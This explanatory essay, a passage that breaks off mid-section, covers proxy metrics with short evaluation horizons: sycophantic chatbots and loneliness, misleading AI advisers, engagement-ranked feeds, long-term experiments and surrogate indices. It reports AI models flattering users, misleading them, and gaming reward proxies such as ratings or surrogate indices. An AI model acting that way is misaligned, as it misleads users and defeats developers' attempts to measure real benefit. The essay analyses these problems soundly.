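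Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, although neither difference had been significant when the trial ended. This may be a sleeper effect, one that is absent or small at first and appears later. If so, a study that stopped measuring on the last day of the trial would have missed it.

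These findings are still fragile. Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations but found one a third as large, which was only just statistically significant ($p = 0.028$). In the one-day group, 74% of people finished, compared with 86% in the two-week group. The two-week group could also earn an \$80 bonus for staying off AI, compared with less than \$6 for the one-day group.

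The trial closest to the GPT-4o case is in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026), which reports five studies with 3,075 people. After three weeks in one study, users of a sycophantic chatbot were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. When people could choose among response styles, most picked the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. Giving users what they prefer would therefore not have prevented the problem.

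None of these trials kept people on their assigned conditions for much longer than a month. 404 Media reported on a survey that followed more than 2,000 people for a year and linked more chatbot use with more loneliness, but the survey didn't assign anyone to use chatbots, so it's also unclear which came first.

### Whether users notice bad advice

A sycophantic model can also leave people with false beliefs. One might expect users to lose trust in an assistant that keeps misleading them, and eventually to rate it badly. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this expectation in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026).

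Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. In the first four discussions, the adviser argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. In the third of the study's four experiments, the last discussion was about the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Only half of the participants learned the correct answer after each discussion.

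| Adviser's record in the first four discussions | Persuaded at the end, with feedback | Persuaded at the end, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

People learned to distrust the bad adviser when they got feedback. Without feedback, the bad adviser did at least as well as the good one (48% against 38%, a gap small enough to be chance). The first two experiments, run at different times, ended with a question that participants felt unsure about. On that question, an adviser that had been wrong four times persuaded 61% of people in the first experiment, where everyone got feedback, and 89% in the second, where nobody did. People mostly began by trusting the adviser and lost trust only when they saw evidence of mistakes. Across the experiments, flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success.

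Jones and colleagues point out that feedback on financial, dietary or career advice often comes late, and that many other things affect how such decisions turn out. Their experiments compared immediate feedback with none, so the results don't show how much people learn from feedback that arrives after six months. The conversations were also short, and the researchers had instructed the adviser to mislead, which a normal assistant's developer wouldn't do. Even so, users who don't find out that advice was wrong have little reason to press the thumbs-down button, however long the developer waits for ratings.

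### What OpenAI promised to change

In its longer post, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to its expert testers, let volunteers try some updates early, improve its evaluations, and describe each update's known limitations. These changes address April's mistakes fairly directly, since the testers' unease could now stop a release. They help most with faults that testers can notice in conversation.

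In its first post, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It said it was revising its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This change is not among the six process improvements listed in the longer second post. Neither post specifies what period counts as long-term, how satisfaction would be measured, or how much weight it would get.

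Outsiders can test a released model for flattery and read the company's release notes, but they can't see which reward signals OpenAI uses or how it weights them. They therefore can't tell from the model's behaviour alone whether OpenAI has kept its promise to give weight to long-term satisfaction. A less flattering model could result from that change or from better tests before release.

Long-term satisfaction would also be a proxy. It would probably catch cases like the laptop, where the buyer eventually discovers the problem, but it would miss cases where a user still believes a false claim a year later. It might also favour a model that people have come to rely on instead of their friends. If OpenAI measured satisfaction by whether people kept using ChatGPT, that reliance would count as success.

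## Social media feeds optimised for engagement

For years, most large social media platforms have chosen what to show people by predicting engagement, such as clicks, comments, shares and videos watched to the end. These signals usually arrive within seconds or minutes of a post appearing, while the effects that worry critics, such as low mood, compulsive habits and angrier politics, would build up over months or years.

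### How a feed ranks posts

*How does News Feed predict what you want to see?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021) describes how Facebook, where all three authors worked, ranks posts. When someone opens the app, the system gathers the posts that person could see, usually more than a thousand. A small model cuts them to about 500. Larger models then estimate how likely the user is to like, comment on or share each post. The system combines these estimates into one score per post, sorts the posts by score, and adjusts the order so that the user doesn't get several videos in a row. This takes a few seconds at most.

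In its simplest form, the score is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_a w_a \, p_a$$

Here $p_a$ is the predicted probability that the user will take action $a$, and $w_a$ is the number of points the company gives that action. Twitter published a formula of this kind in 2023. Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, noted that it gave a high weight to negative feedback, such as pressing "not interested". According to figures relayed by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, a like counted half as much as a retweet, and a reply that the tweet's author responded to counted 75 times as much as a retweet. Twitter is now called X, and PPC Land reports that the ranking code X released in January 2026 replaces hand-written rules with a large neural network. The network still scores posts by the actions it predicts users will take.

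The models learn these probabilities from how earlier users responded to earlier posts. Their evaluation horizon is very short, because a user's state of mind next year can't affect what a model learns from today's click. Companies like engagement data because it is plentiful, inexpensive to collect and available almost immediately. Nobody collects comparable data on slow changes in mood, and those changes would also be hard to trace to particular posts.

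Lada and colleagues explain that, as well as using clicks, Facebook surveyed users about whether a post was worth their time or how meaningful an interaction was, and used the answers when combining the predictions. This can correct for posts that people click on and regret a moment later. But the questions concern single posts and interactions, so, like ratings of single chatbot replies, they miss effects that build up over a year of using the feed.

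### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2017 Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less. Facebook responded with a new measure, meaningful social interactions (MSI), which its staff put together in just over a month. Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would favour posts likely to start conversations between friends and family, and show fewer posts from publishers and businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable.

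Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN Business article based on internal documents, explains how staff chose the points. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, and studied experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments. A company spokeswoman told her that Facebook had also run three tests on a subset of users before launch. The points for the first half of 2018 were:

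| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji (such as "angry"), or reshare without text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz's Wall Street Journal investigation, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021), gives the same point values except for event replies, which were worth up to 30. Facebook could then multiply the points according to how well the two people knew each other, for example by 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

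A made-up example shows what these weights favour. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 2% chance of adding an emoji and a 1% chance of writing a long comment. The photo scores $0.20 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.60$. For an infuriating news story, the chances are 5% for a like, 6% for an angry emoji and 4% for a long comment, so the story scores $0.05 + 0.30 + 1.20 = 1.55$. The user is four times as likely to like the photo, but the story ranks higher, mainly because a long comment counts for 30 points whether it is friendly or hostile.

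By April 2018, three months after launch, staff could see that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook on Android phones each day. That summer, data scientists surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. But most of the usage figures looked good. Tests in August showed that MSI had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. Time spent on the platform fell, according to Hagey and Horwitz, but rose according to a 2019 research note that Metz saw.

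The effect on what people posted took longer to appear, and outsiders pointed it out. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, told Facebook that its most divisive material was now the most successful. In November a Facebook researcher checked and found that links with more negative comments got more clicks, for BuzzFeed and for 13 other popular publishers and sites. In April 2019, more than a year after the change launched, two Facebook researchers reported complaints from political parties in Europe. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties said they felt trapped in negative campaigning.

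An ordinary A/B test would have had trouble detecting this, because both groups read posts by the same politicians. If the politicians become angrier, both groups see angrier posts, and the difference between the groups stays small.

The 80% figure is a party's estimate of its own behaviour, and both parties and publishers had an interest in blaming Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but that count covers the 15 months after the autumn 2017 clashes over Catalan independence, which probably explain some of the rise. A Facebook spokesman told them that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. The documents are good evidence that the weights changed what some people chose to post, but they don't measure the effect on politics as a whole.

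Facebook later adjusted the formula. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* reports that at the last moment staff dropped a 2019 proposal to lower the value of emojis, and that Facebook cut the value to 1.5 likes in 2020. Later that year the company planned to reduce "angry" to zero. In the made-up example, that change would lower the news story's score from 1.55 to 1.25, still twice the photo's, because most of the story's points come from comments.

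### What Twitter users said they wanted

Engagement can also differ from what people want at the moment they read a post. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) measured this difference on Twitter in February 2023. The researchers recruited 806 regular users in the United States, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for them. The researchers separately gathered the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

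The tweets the algorithm chose were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents and slightly better about their own side. They also reported more of every emotion, with the biggest increase in anger. The researchers had expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their feeds bring people back.

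Participants also said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological list, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so a company that looked only at time spent would have missed this dissatisfaction with the political tweets.

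Milli and colleagues then built a third list from the tweets that each person said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility overall, but mostly because it left out tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents remained about as common. Using stated preferences might therefore make feeds more pleasant but also more one-sided. The researchers chose from only about 20 tweets per person, so a platform with thousands of posts might get a different result.

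People gave these preferences right after reading each tweet, so a feed built on them would still have a short evaluation horizon. The study is good evidence that engagement is a poor proxy for what users want from political posts, but it can't show how either feed affects users over several years. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

### Three months around the 2020 election

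The largest experiments on longer-term effects took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, a team of academics and Meta employees, moved a random group of consenting users to a chronological feed for three months, while the rest kept the usual algorithm. People on the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts, including more from untrustworthy sources. Their dislike of the opposing party did not change significantly. In a second experiment, the same team removed reshared posts from people's feeds. These people saw less political news, but the change had no detectable effect on their opinions.

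The comparison group is disputed. Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election to limit false and inflammatory posts. The users who kept "the usual algorithm" may therefore have had a milder one than normal. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair for those months, but we may not learn much from it about the algorithm Facebook ran in 2018 or 2019.

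A second objection is that a chronological feed removes the ranking but not the posts that people wrote with the ranking in mind. The politicians who changed their style after 2018 were still posting, and people on the chronological feed could read their posts. Milli and colleagues raise this objection to the Facebook experiment and acknowledge that it also applies to their own study. The algorithm also influences whom people follow, so years of ranking affect even a chronological feed. Both effects would make the difference between the two feeds smaller than the difference between a world with the algorithm and a world that had never had it.

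The experiments also tested the effect of leaving the algorithm after years of use. If a user's dislike of the other party developed between 2016 and 2020, three months on a different feed might not undo it, even if the old feed had helped to cause it.

The null result is evidence against a large, fast effect on individual users, but much weaker evidence against a slow one. Suppose an experiment can rule out any effect above 0.05 standard deviations after three months. An effect that grew steadily at just under that rate would reach almost 0.2 after a year and almost 1.0, a very large effect, after five years. Few effects grow so steadily, though, and many fade as people get used to a change, so the lack of longer-term data is not evidence of harm. Researchers could test for a slow effect with a holdback, a randomly chosen group that stays off the algorithm for years, but people in that group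 would still read posts written for everyone else.

### Teenagers and mental health

Researchers disagree more strongly about teenagers, partly because the studies measure different things. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. This suggests that screens matter little for the average teenager. However, the surveys covered other technology as well as social media, and they can't show whether technology use makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use technology more.

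Facebook opened to American colleges one group at a time from 2004. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) compared students' mental health before and after it arrived, using colleges that didn't have it yet as a control group. Mental health got worse by about 0.085 standard deviations. Facebook had no engagement-ranked feed at the time, so ranking can't explain this result. The researchers point to students comparing themselves unfavourably with others.

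In experiments, researchers usually ask people to give up social media for a while. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports that American adults paid to leave Facebook for four weeks became happier by about 0.09 standard deviations. Ferguson (2024), in *Do social media experiments prove a link with mental health*, combined 27 experiments and found an average effect too small to distinguish from zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, who argue that social media has harmed teenagers, replied that his average mixed breaks of a few days with breaks of several weeks, and that the longer ones tended to help. People may first go through something like withdrawal, which would explain this pattern. But Haidt and Rausch sorted a fairly small group of studies by length after seeing the results, so new experiments are needed to confirm their explanation.

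A small average effect can also hide serious harm to a few people. If social media made 2% of users worse off by one standard deviation and did nothing to the rest, the average would change by only 0.02 standard deviations, which almost none of these studies could detect. None of the studies randomly assigned children to use or avoid social media from age nine and followed them into adulthood. Such a trial would be very hard to run, and even if it happened, the children who stayed off would miss whatever their friends were doing online.

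### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube negligent in the design of their platforms. The plaintiff, Kaley, whom the court papers call KGM, was 20 and had sued in 2023. She said that she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that compulsive use had contributed to her depression, suicidal thoughts and body dysmorphia, a condition in which people fixate on flaws in their appearance. The verdict came about 14 years after she says she first used YouTube.

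CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jury awarded \$3 million in compensation and \$3 million in punitive damages, with Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%. The jurors found that the companies knew their platforms could harm minors and failed to warn users adequately. They deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days and were not unanimous.

According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the jury found that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing Kaley's harm. In California law, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It has to be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. A jury can therefore find a company liable even if family problems also played a large part, and it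 doesn't need to decide what social media does to the average teenager, which is the question researchers ask.

Most of the evidence about Kaley herself came from people's accounts of her past. She described spending whole days on social media and getting a "rush" from likes and notifications, and said she hadn't had the feelings linked to her body dysmorphia before she started using social media and its beauty filters. Victoria Burke, a therapist who treated her in 2019, testified that activity on the platforms could "make or break her mood".

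The companies denied causing Kaley's mental health problems. They pointed to her family history, difficulties at home and school, and learning disabilities, and argued that she had used their platforms to cope with problems she already had. Meta also said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. The surveys leave the same uncertainty about cause and effect, but it's harder to settle for one person because nobody can observe how Kaley would have grown up without Instagram. The jury could still reasonably conclude that the platforms contributed, since the test didn't require a precise estimate of how much.

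The verdict also provides little direct evidence about ranking. Section 230, a provision of American law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts to the bottom of the page. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that the court repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. The jury's findings therefore concern the features that kept Kaley watching, and don't show that choosing posts by predicted engagement harmed her.

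On 9 June Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Daily Journal's *Judge upholds $6M social media addiction verdict against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports that she rejected the companies' arguments from Section 230 and the First Amendment. She also held that the evidence at trial was sufficient, according to Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a statement from a firm that represents Kaley. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube on 13 July, but neither had yet set out its arguments. The appeals are likely to focus on whether the law allows claims about design at all, so a victory for the companies might leave the question of harm unanswered.

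The next test cases ended before another jury could weigh this kind of evidence. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) reports that one plaintiff settled with three companies before an August trial and dropped her claims against Meta. Meta and Snap then settled with two more teenagers shortly before opening statements in November. In August Meta had also agreed to change Instagram and Facebook in settlements with nearly every US state and territory, worth up to \$18 billion according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial, so the settlements are weak evidence about what the platforms did to teenagers.

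Organisations that say they bore the costs of the harm may find it harder to sue than individuals. Curley (2026) reports in *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* that on 9 November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims over children's mental health. That ruling came in a separate case and does not decide the appeals against Kaley's verdict.

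## Estimating long-run effects early at Google and Netflix

Users who slowly lose interest cost online companies money, so these companies have a reason to measure delayed effects. They can also assign millions of people at random to different versions of a product. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Large platforms run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, but they typically stop each one after three days to three months. To learn about later effects, they run a few experiments for much longer or predict the late outcome from early measurements.

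### How Google measured users learning to ignore adverts

Google's search advertising team wanted to know whether people learn to ignore adverts after seeing poor ones or many of them, an effect called ads blindness. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe how they measured it in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. They identified users by cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser, and kept each cookie on the same version of the results page for months.

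Running the experiment for months isn't enough by itself. Suppose group A sees two adverts per page and group B sees four. After three months, the groups click differently partly because their pages differ and partly because the users have changed. The effect of the differing pages is often much larger, and it shifts with the seasons and other updates to the search engine. The team found it basically impossible to adjust for those shifts with a statistical model.

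They solved this by adding a post-period after the main experiment, in which both groups see the same page. Any difference that remains must come from what the users saw earlier. If users from group A now click on 3.0% of adverts and users from group B on 2.7%, the extra adverts have made group B 10% less willing to click. They also showed both groups the same page before the experiment to check that the groups started out alike.

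A post-period gives no results until the experiment is over, so the team added a second experiment that showed version B to a new random set of cookies each day. Those cookies received version A on nearly all other days. Users in the original experiment had been seeing version B for weeks, so comparing the two groups on the same day showed the learned behaviour as it developed.

In ten such studies, which varied the number of adverts and how Google ranked them, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve:

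$$\text{learned change after } t \text{ days} = L\,(1 - e^{-\beta t})$$

Here $L$ is the final change and $\beta$ sets how fast users learn. If half of the change happens in the first 30 days, about 28% of it has happened by the end of a two-week experiment, and about 88% by the end of a three-month experiment.

A delayed drop in clicks can reverse a decision. Suppose that extra adverts raise revenue by 10% at first (a made-up figure), but users eventually click 12% less. Revenue ends up at $1.10 \times 0.88 \approx 0.97$ of its original level, a 3% loss. After two weeks, when clicks have fallen by only 3.3%, the company still sees a gain of about 6%.

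The team then built models to predict the learned change from early measurements. According to *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the conference paper on the same work, the change depended mainly on the quality of the adverts people had seen or clicked, judged by each advert's relevance and the page it led to. Each data point was a study of about three months, so the team had few of them and kept the models simple. The models predicted the effects of many changes to the advertising system, but the effects of changes to the page's design were much harder to predict.

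In 2011 Google used the results to change the auction that decides which adverts appear, giving more weight to whether users were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues report was good for both users and the business. This is Google's own account, but Sigerson and colleagues also found that the effects of adverts build up slowly. In their 21-month experiment at Pandora, a music-streaming service, effects after a year could be more than double those at two months.

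Google's method has the same limitation as the studies of Facebook's feed, because it can't measure how advertisers or publishers respond to a change that reaches everyone.

### Holdbacks and effects that change direction

A company can also withhold a change from a holdback group for years. In a Facebook experiment, a random subset of users saw no adverts in their feeds. The trial registry entry, *Experiment Registration for The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, lists its dates as July 2013 to June 2025. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms keep such groups to measure the combined effect of many changes over the longer term.

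In another holdback, Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its usual quality adjustments, including its penalties for clickbait. After one month, these users were more active than others by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active. A ranking system trained on the one-month figures would have learned to drop the penalties.

Sigerson and colleagues describe similar reversals elsewhere. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, people watched 0.5% less than the comparison group after three weeks but more after three months. When Facebook sent only the most relevant notifications, users spent less time on it at first and more after a year. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse, users put more effort into rewording their searches but gradually came back less often. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled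 Experiments*, a Microsoft paper, points out that bad results can therefore increase a search engine's share of searches in the short term.

Most experts at the workshop thought such reversals were rare and that published work overstates them because they make interesting stories. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find one experiment in which a statistically significant result had later become significant in the opposite direction. If that is typical, short experiments usually get the direction of an effect right, even when they get its size wrong.

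The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Companies usually stop ordinary experiments early if the effect is very large, so the ones that run long are not a representative sample. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on how effects change over time is scarce. The known reversals also cluster in content quality, pricing, and games that push players hard to spend money. Training an AI assistant changes the quality of content, so a low rate of reversals across all product changes is little reassurance.

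Long experiments also have practical limits. Engineers have to maintain the old version of the product, and the people in the holdback may miss real improvements. The version under test often changes during the experiment, because its developers keep updating it or its algorithm learns from new data. After a year, the company may have measured the combined effect of a series of versions without knowing what the latest one does.

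### How the surrogate index works

Waiting a year is too slow for most decisions. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to estimate a late effect from early data. A surrogate is an early measurement used to predict a late outcome, and the method combines several surrogates into one prediction. It needs an experiment that has early measurements but no late outcome yet, and older data that records both but doesn't need to include the treatment.

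The first step is to fit the late outcome to the early measurements in the older data. With late outcome $Y$, surrogates $S$ and background characteristics $X$, the surrogate index is the average late outcome among people with given values of the other two:

$$\mu(s, x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S = s,\ X = x\,]$$

Next, the researcher uses this formula to predict the late outcome of each person in the new experiment, then compares the average prediction in the treated group with the average in the control group. The difference is the estimated long-run effect.

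Suppose a city runs a job-training scheme and wants to know its effect on employment over nine years. In older records, the share of those years that a person spends in work is best predicted by

$$0.10 + 0.30 \times (\text{share of first year in work}) + 0.02 \times (\text{first-year quarterly earnings, in thousands of dollars})$$

In the new experiment, trained people work for 45% of the first year and earn \$1,900 a quarter, while the control group works for 35% and earns \$1,400. The index is $0.10 + 0.135 + 0.038 = 0.273$ for the trained group and $0.10 + 0.105 + 0.028 = 0.233$ for the control group. The estimated long-run effect is 4 percentage points, well below the 10-point gap in first-year employment, because an early job only partly predicts a later one.

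The method relies on three assumptions:

- **Treatment is as good as random.** Nothing that influences the outcome also determines who gets the treatment, apart from background characteristics that the researcher adjusts for. A randomised experiment satisfies this by design.
- **The surrogates capture the whole effect.** Once the surrogates and background are known, knowing whether someone was treated adds nothing to the prediction. Smaller school classes might break this rule by improving social skills that raise earnings but don't show up in test scores. Some heart drugs broke it by suppressing irregular heartbeats while increasing deaths.
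- **The old relation still holds.** People with the same surrogates and background have the same average late outcome in the new experiment as in the older data. The older data must also include people with surrogate values like those in the experiment.

Athey and colleagues prove that these assumptions cannot be tested with the two datasets the method needs. A researcher can check them only by waiting to observe the late outcomes in at least one experiment.

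The second assumption can also fail because of a hidden cause. People with a lot of free time use an app heavily now and will probably still use it next year. Their current use predicts their later use without causing it, so getting other people to use the app more now may have no lasting effect. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the method to handle this kind of hidden cause. In the Pandora experiment, estimates from non-experimental data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

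### Testing the index on a job-training programme

Athey and colleagues tested the method on Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN), a Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomised trial began in the late 1980s, and employment records later covered nine years, or 36 quarters. In Riverside County, 4,405 people were in the programme and 1,040 were in the control group. The programme raised employment there by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years.

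The team then tested the index without using this result. They used only the early quarters of data from Riverside and fitted the index on 13,725 people at three other sites, ignoring who had received the programme there. For comparison, they calculated a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will equal the average over all nine years.

| Quarters of early data | Naive estimate (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
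|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the true effect, seven and a half years early. The naive estimate was nearly twice the true effect because the programme's early gains shrank over time. The index did almost as well on earnings, estimating \$239 a quarter when the true effect was \$249. The naive estimate was \$327.

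In the first row of the table, the index used one quarter of data and gave 1.1 points with a standard error of only 0.3. That was further from the truth than the naive estimate. A standard error measures the uncertainty from having a limited sample, so it can be small even when the surrogates miss most of the effect.

The researchers could see that six quarters were enough because they had data for all 36. Someone evaluating a new programme would have to guess how many quarters they need, or rely on earlier studies of similar programmes. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a library of surrogate indices that have matched real long-term results.

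The third assumption also failed a direct check. People in Riverside went on to work slightly less than people elsewhere with the same early record and background, and the difference was statistically significant. Riverside urged people to take any job, while the other sites put more emphasis on training. The index still worked, probably because the gap was the same for everyone and so cancelled out when the two groups were compared. This would not have happened if the gap had varied with the surrogates.

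Most of the precision comes from the assumptions. Without the second assumption, six quarters of data were consistent with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points. Dropping only the third gave a range from −7.6 to +19.4. The data alone couldn't show whether the programme had helped or harmed people in the long run.

### Netflix's check on 200 past experiments

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, tested the method on 200 Netflix experiments on personalised recommendations, with 1,098 versions under test. They predicted each version's effect over 63 days using only the first 14 days of data on the same measure. Then they checked whether the prediction led to the same conclusion as the full 63 days of data.

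The index and the 63-day results led to the same conclusion about 95% of the time. None of the versions the index would have launched was significantly harmful at 63 days, and 79% were significantly positive. The index found 65% of all the versions that were significantly positive at 63 days.

Zhang and colleagues argue that missing a third of the good versions is acceptable if the company runs more experiments. At a 65% success rate, Netflix would need about 53% more two-week experiments for the same total gain, and shortening experiments from two months to two weeks makes room for up to four times as many. This assumes that further experiments need few resources and that their gains add up.

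The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks. About 79% of the versions had no significant effect at 63 days, so always predicting that result would give 79% agreement. The paper's rounded figures are also slightly inconsistent, because the index found no significant effect for about 86.5% of versions, which would limit agreement to about 92.5%. The outcome was an average over all 63 days, so the first 14 days were part of what the index was predicting. Two months is also a short time to see a habit form or fade.

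Netflix has also used past experiments to choose better early measures. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how its researchers compared rules for launching changes on 123 past tests similar to those they expected to run. The early measure that performed best is a weighted combination of several others, and Netflix had since computed it for 257 tests. Using past experiments avoids some of the problems of non-experimental data because the company made the changes on purpose.

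### What happens when a system optimises the index

All these companies used predictions to judge changes that people had designed, often with some other goal. An AI developer could go further and train a model directly on a surrogate index, giving it high reward when the index predicts a good late outcome. Training would then favor whatever raises the index, including changes that break the relation between the index and the outcome.

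Sigerson and colleagues give an example that a workshop participant called "metric gaming". In past experiments, changes that made people return after seven days also tended to keep them for 60 days. A team could exploit this by sending a notification every seven days. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 60% of users who come back on day 7 are still active on day 60, compared with 20% of those who don't. Half of all users come back on day 7, so 40% are active on day 60. The notification raises the share who come back to 70%, and the index predicts that 48% will be active on day 60.

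But if the extra users only glance at the notification and otherwise behave as before, 40% will still be active on day 60. Among those who came back on day 7, the share still active on day 60 will fall from 60% to 49%. Optimising day-7 return has made it a weaker predictor of day-60 activity. A new index fitted to the new data will reflect this, but only after another 60 days.

Optimisation also exploits errors that are harmless in a single test. Suppose a developer compares 1,000 versions of a model that all have no real long-run effect, and the index is wrong about each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. The version with the highest index will appear about 3.2 points better by chance. With ten versions, the best would appear about 1.5 points better. Training a model involves far more choices than either, and some errors may be systematic, so a model can find one and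 keep using it.

It can also push the surrogates far outside the range in the older data, where the index's predictions are only guesses. In the shop experiment, training on immediate ratings gave a chatbot near-perfect scores from customers who would have been better off buying nothing. An index fitted on honest sales conversations would have predicted that these customers would be happy a year later, because high ratings in honest conversations usually did follow from good advice. A chatbot also has more direct influence over its surrogates than a notification does, because it talks to the person who gives the rating.

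Using more surrogates helps somewhat. Athey and colleagues consider clickbait adverts, which increase clicks without making anyone more interested in the product. An index based only on clicks would wrongly predict more sales, but one that also includes time spent on the seller's website would be more accurate. A system that optimises both measures could still keep people on the website without selling them anything.

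Some evidence suggests that modest optimisation can work. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to choose which customers should receive a treatment, then compared that policy with one based on actual revenue over 18 months. Sigerson and colleagues report that the two gave similar results, although the comparison had too little data to detect a modest difference. A policy chosen from revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. But the surrogate-index policy only decided who got a fixed treatment, whereas a language model can invent new behaviour.

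Google's advert models are also encouraging, because Google used them to change its auction and the change held up in long-term studies. The models used early measures that were close to the cause of the late effect, since people learn to ignore adverts when the adverts are bad. An index of whether an assistant's advice was accurate would probably remain more reliable under optimisation than an index of whether users liked it, though accuracy often takes a lot of work to check.

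Even a good index needs regular testing against long-term outcomes from the system it was used to train. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company must run at least some long experiments to validate an index, and that indices fitted on old experiments go out of date. An AI developer using an index to predict one-year outcomes would need users who stayed on the same model for a year before it could learn whether training had made the predictions unreliable.

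## Surrogate outcomes in medicine, from heart drugs to sepsis algorithms

Doctors relied on surrogate outcomes long before technology companies did, and a heart-drug trial in the 1980s showed how badly an accepted one can fail. After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart and can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping blood. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. A portable heart monitor could show that a drug was suppressing them long before anyone could know whether it prevented deaths.

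### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing the extra beats saved lives. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, the patients had survived a heart attack between 6 days and 2 years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. The researchers randomised only people whose extra beats a drug could suppress, so everyone in the trial had already met doctors' standard for successful treatment.

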